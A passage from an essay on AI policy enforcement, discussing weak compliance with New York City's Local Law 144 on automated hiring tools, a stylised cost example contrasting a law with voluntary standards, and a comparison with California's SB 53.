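Few employers then visibly did what the law asked. Researchers led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it largely decides the outcome, for example by counting for more than any other criterion. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and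 outsiders can't check. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance", because an employer that published nothing could have ignored the law or could have been outside its scope.

The city mostly waited for complaints, and candidates who don't know that software has scored them can't complain. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had itself reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

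In the invented example, a law cuts the harm from 100 to 40 if everyone obeys it. If only half the industry does, the harm falls to 70, the same as under the voluntary standard, and the campaigners, who spent 30 to get the law, would have done better to accept the companies' offer. A campaigner choosing between a law and a voluntary framework therefore has to ask who will enforce the law, and with what staff.

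Local Law 144 failed in ways familiar from voluntary frameworks. Employers decided whether it applied to them, it set no minimum result for tools, and hardly anyone looked for breaches. California's SB 53 shares the last two weaknesses but avoids the first, because developers can't easily redefine their revenue or the computing power used to train their models.
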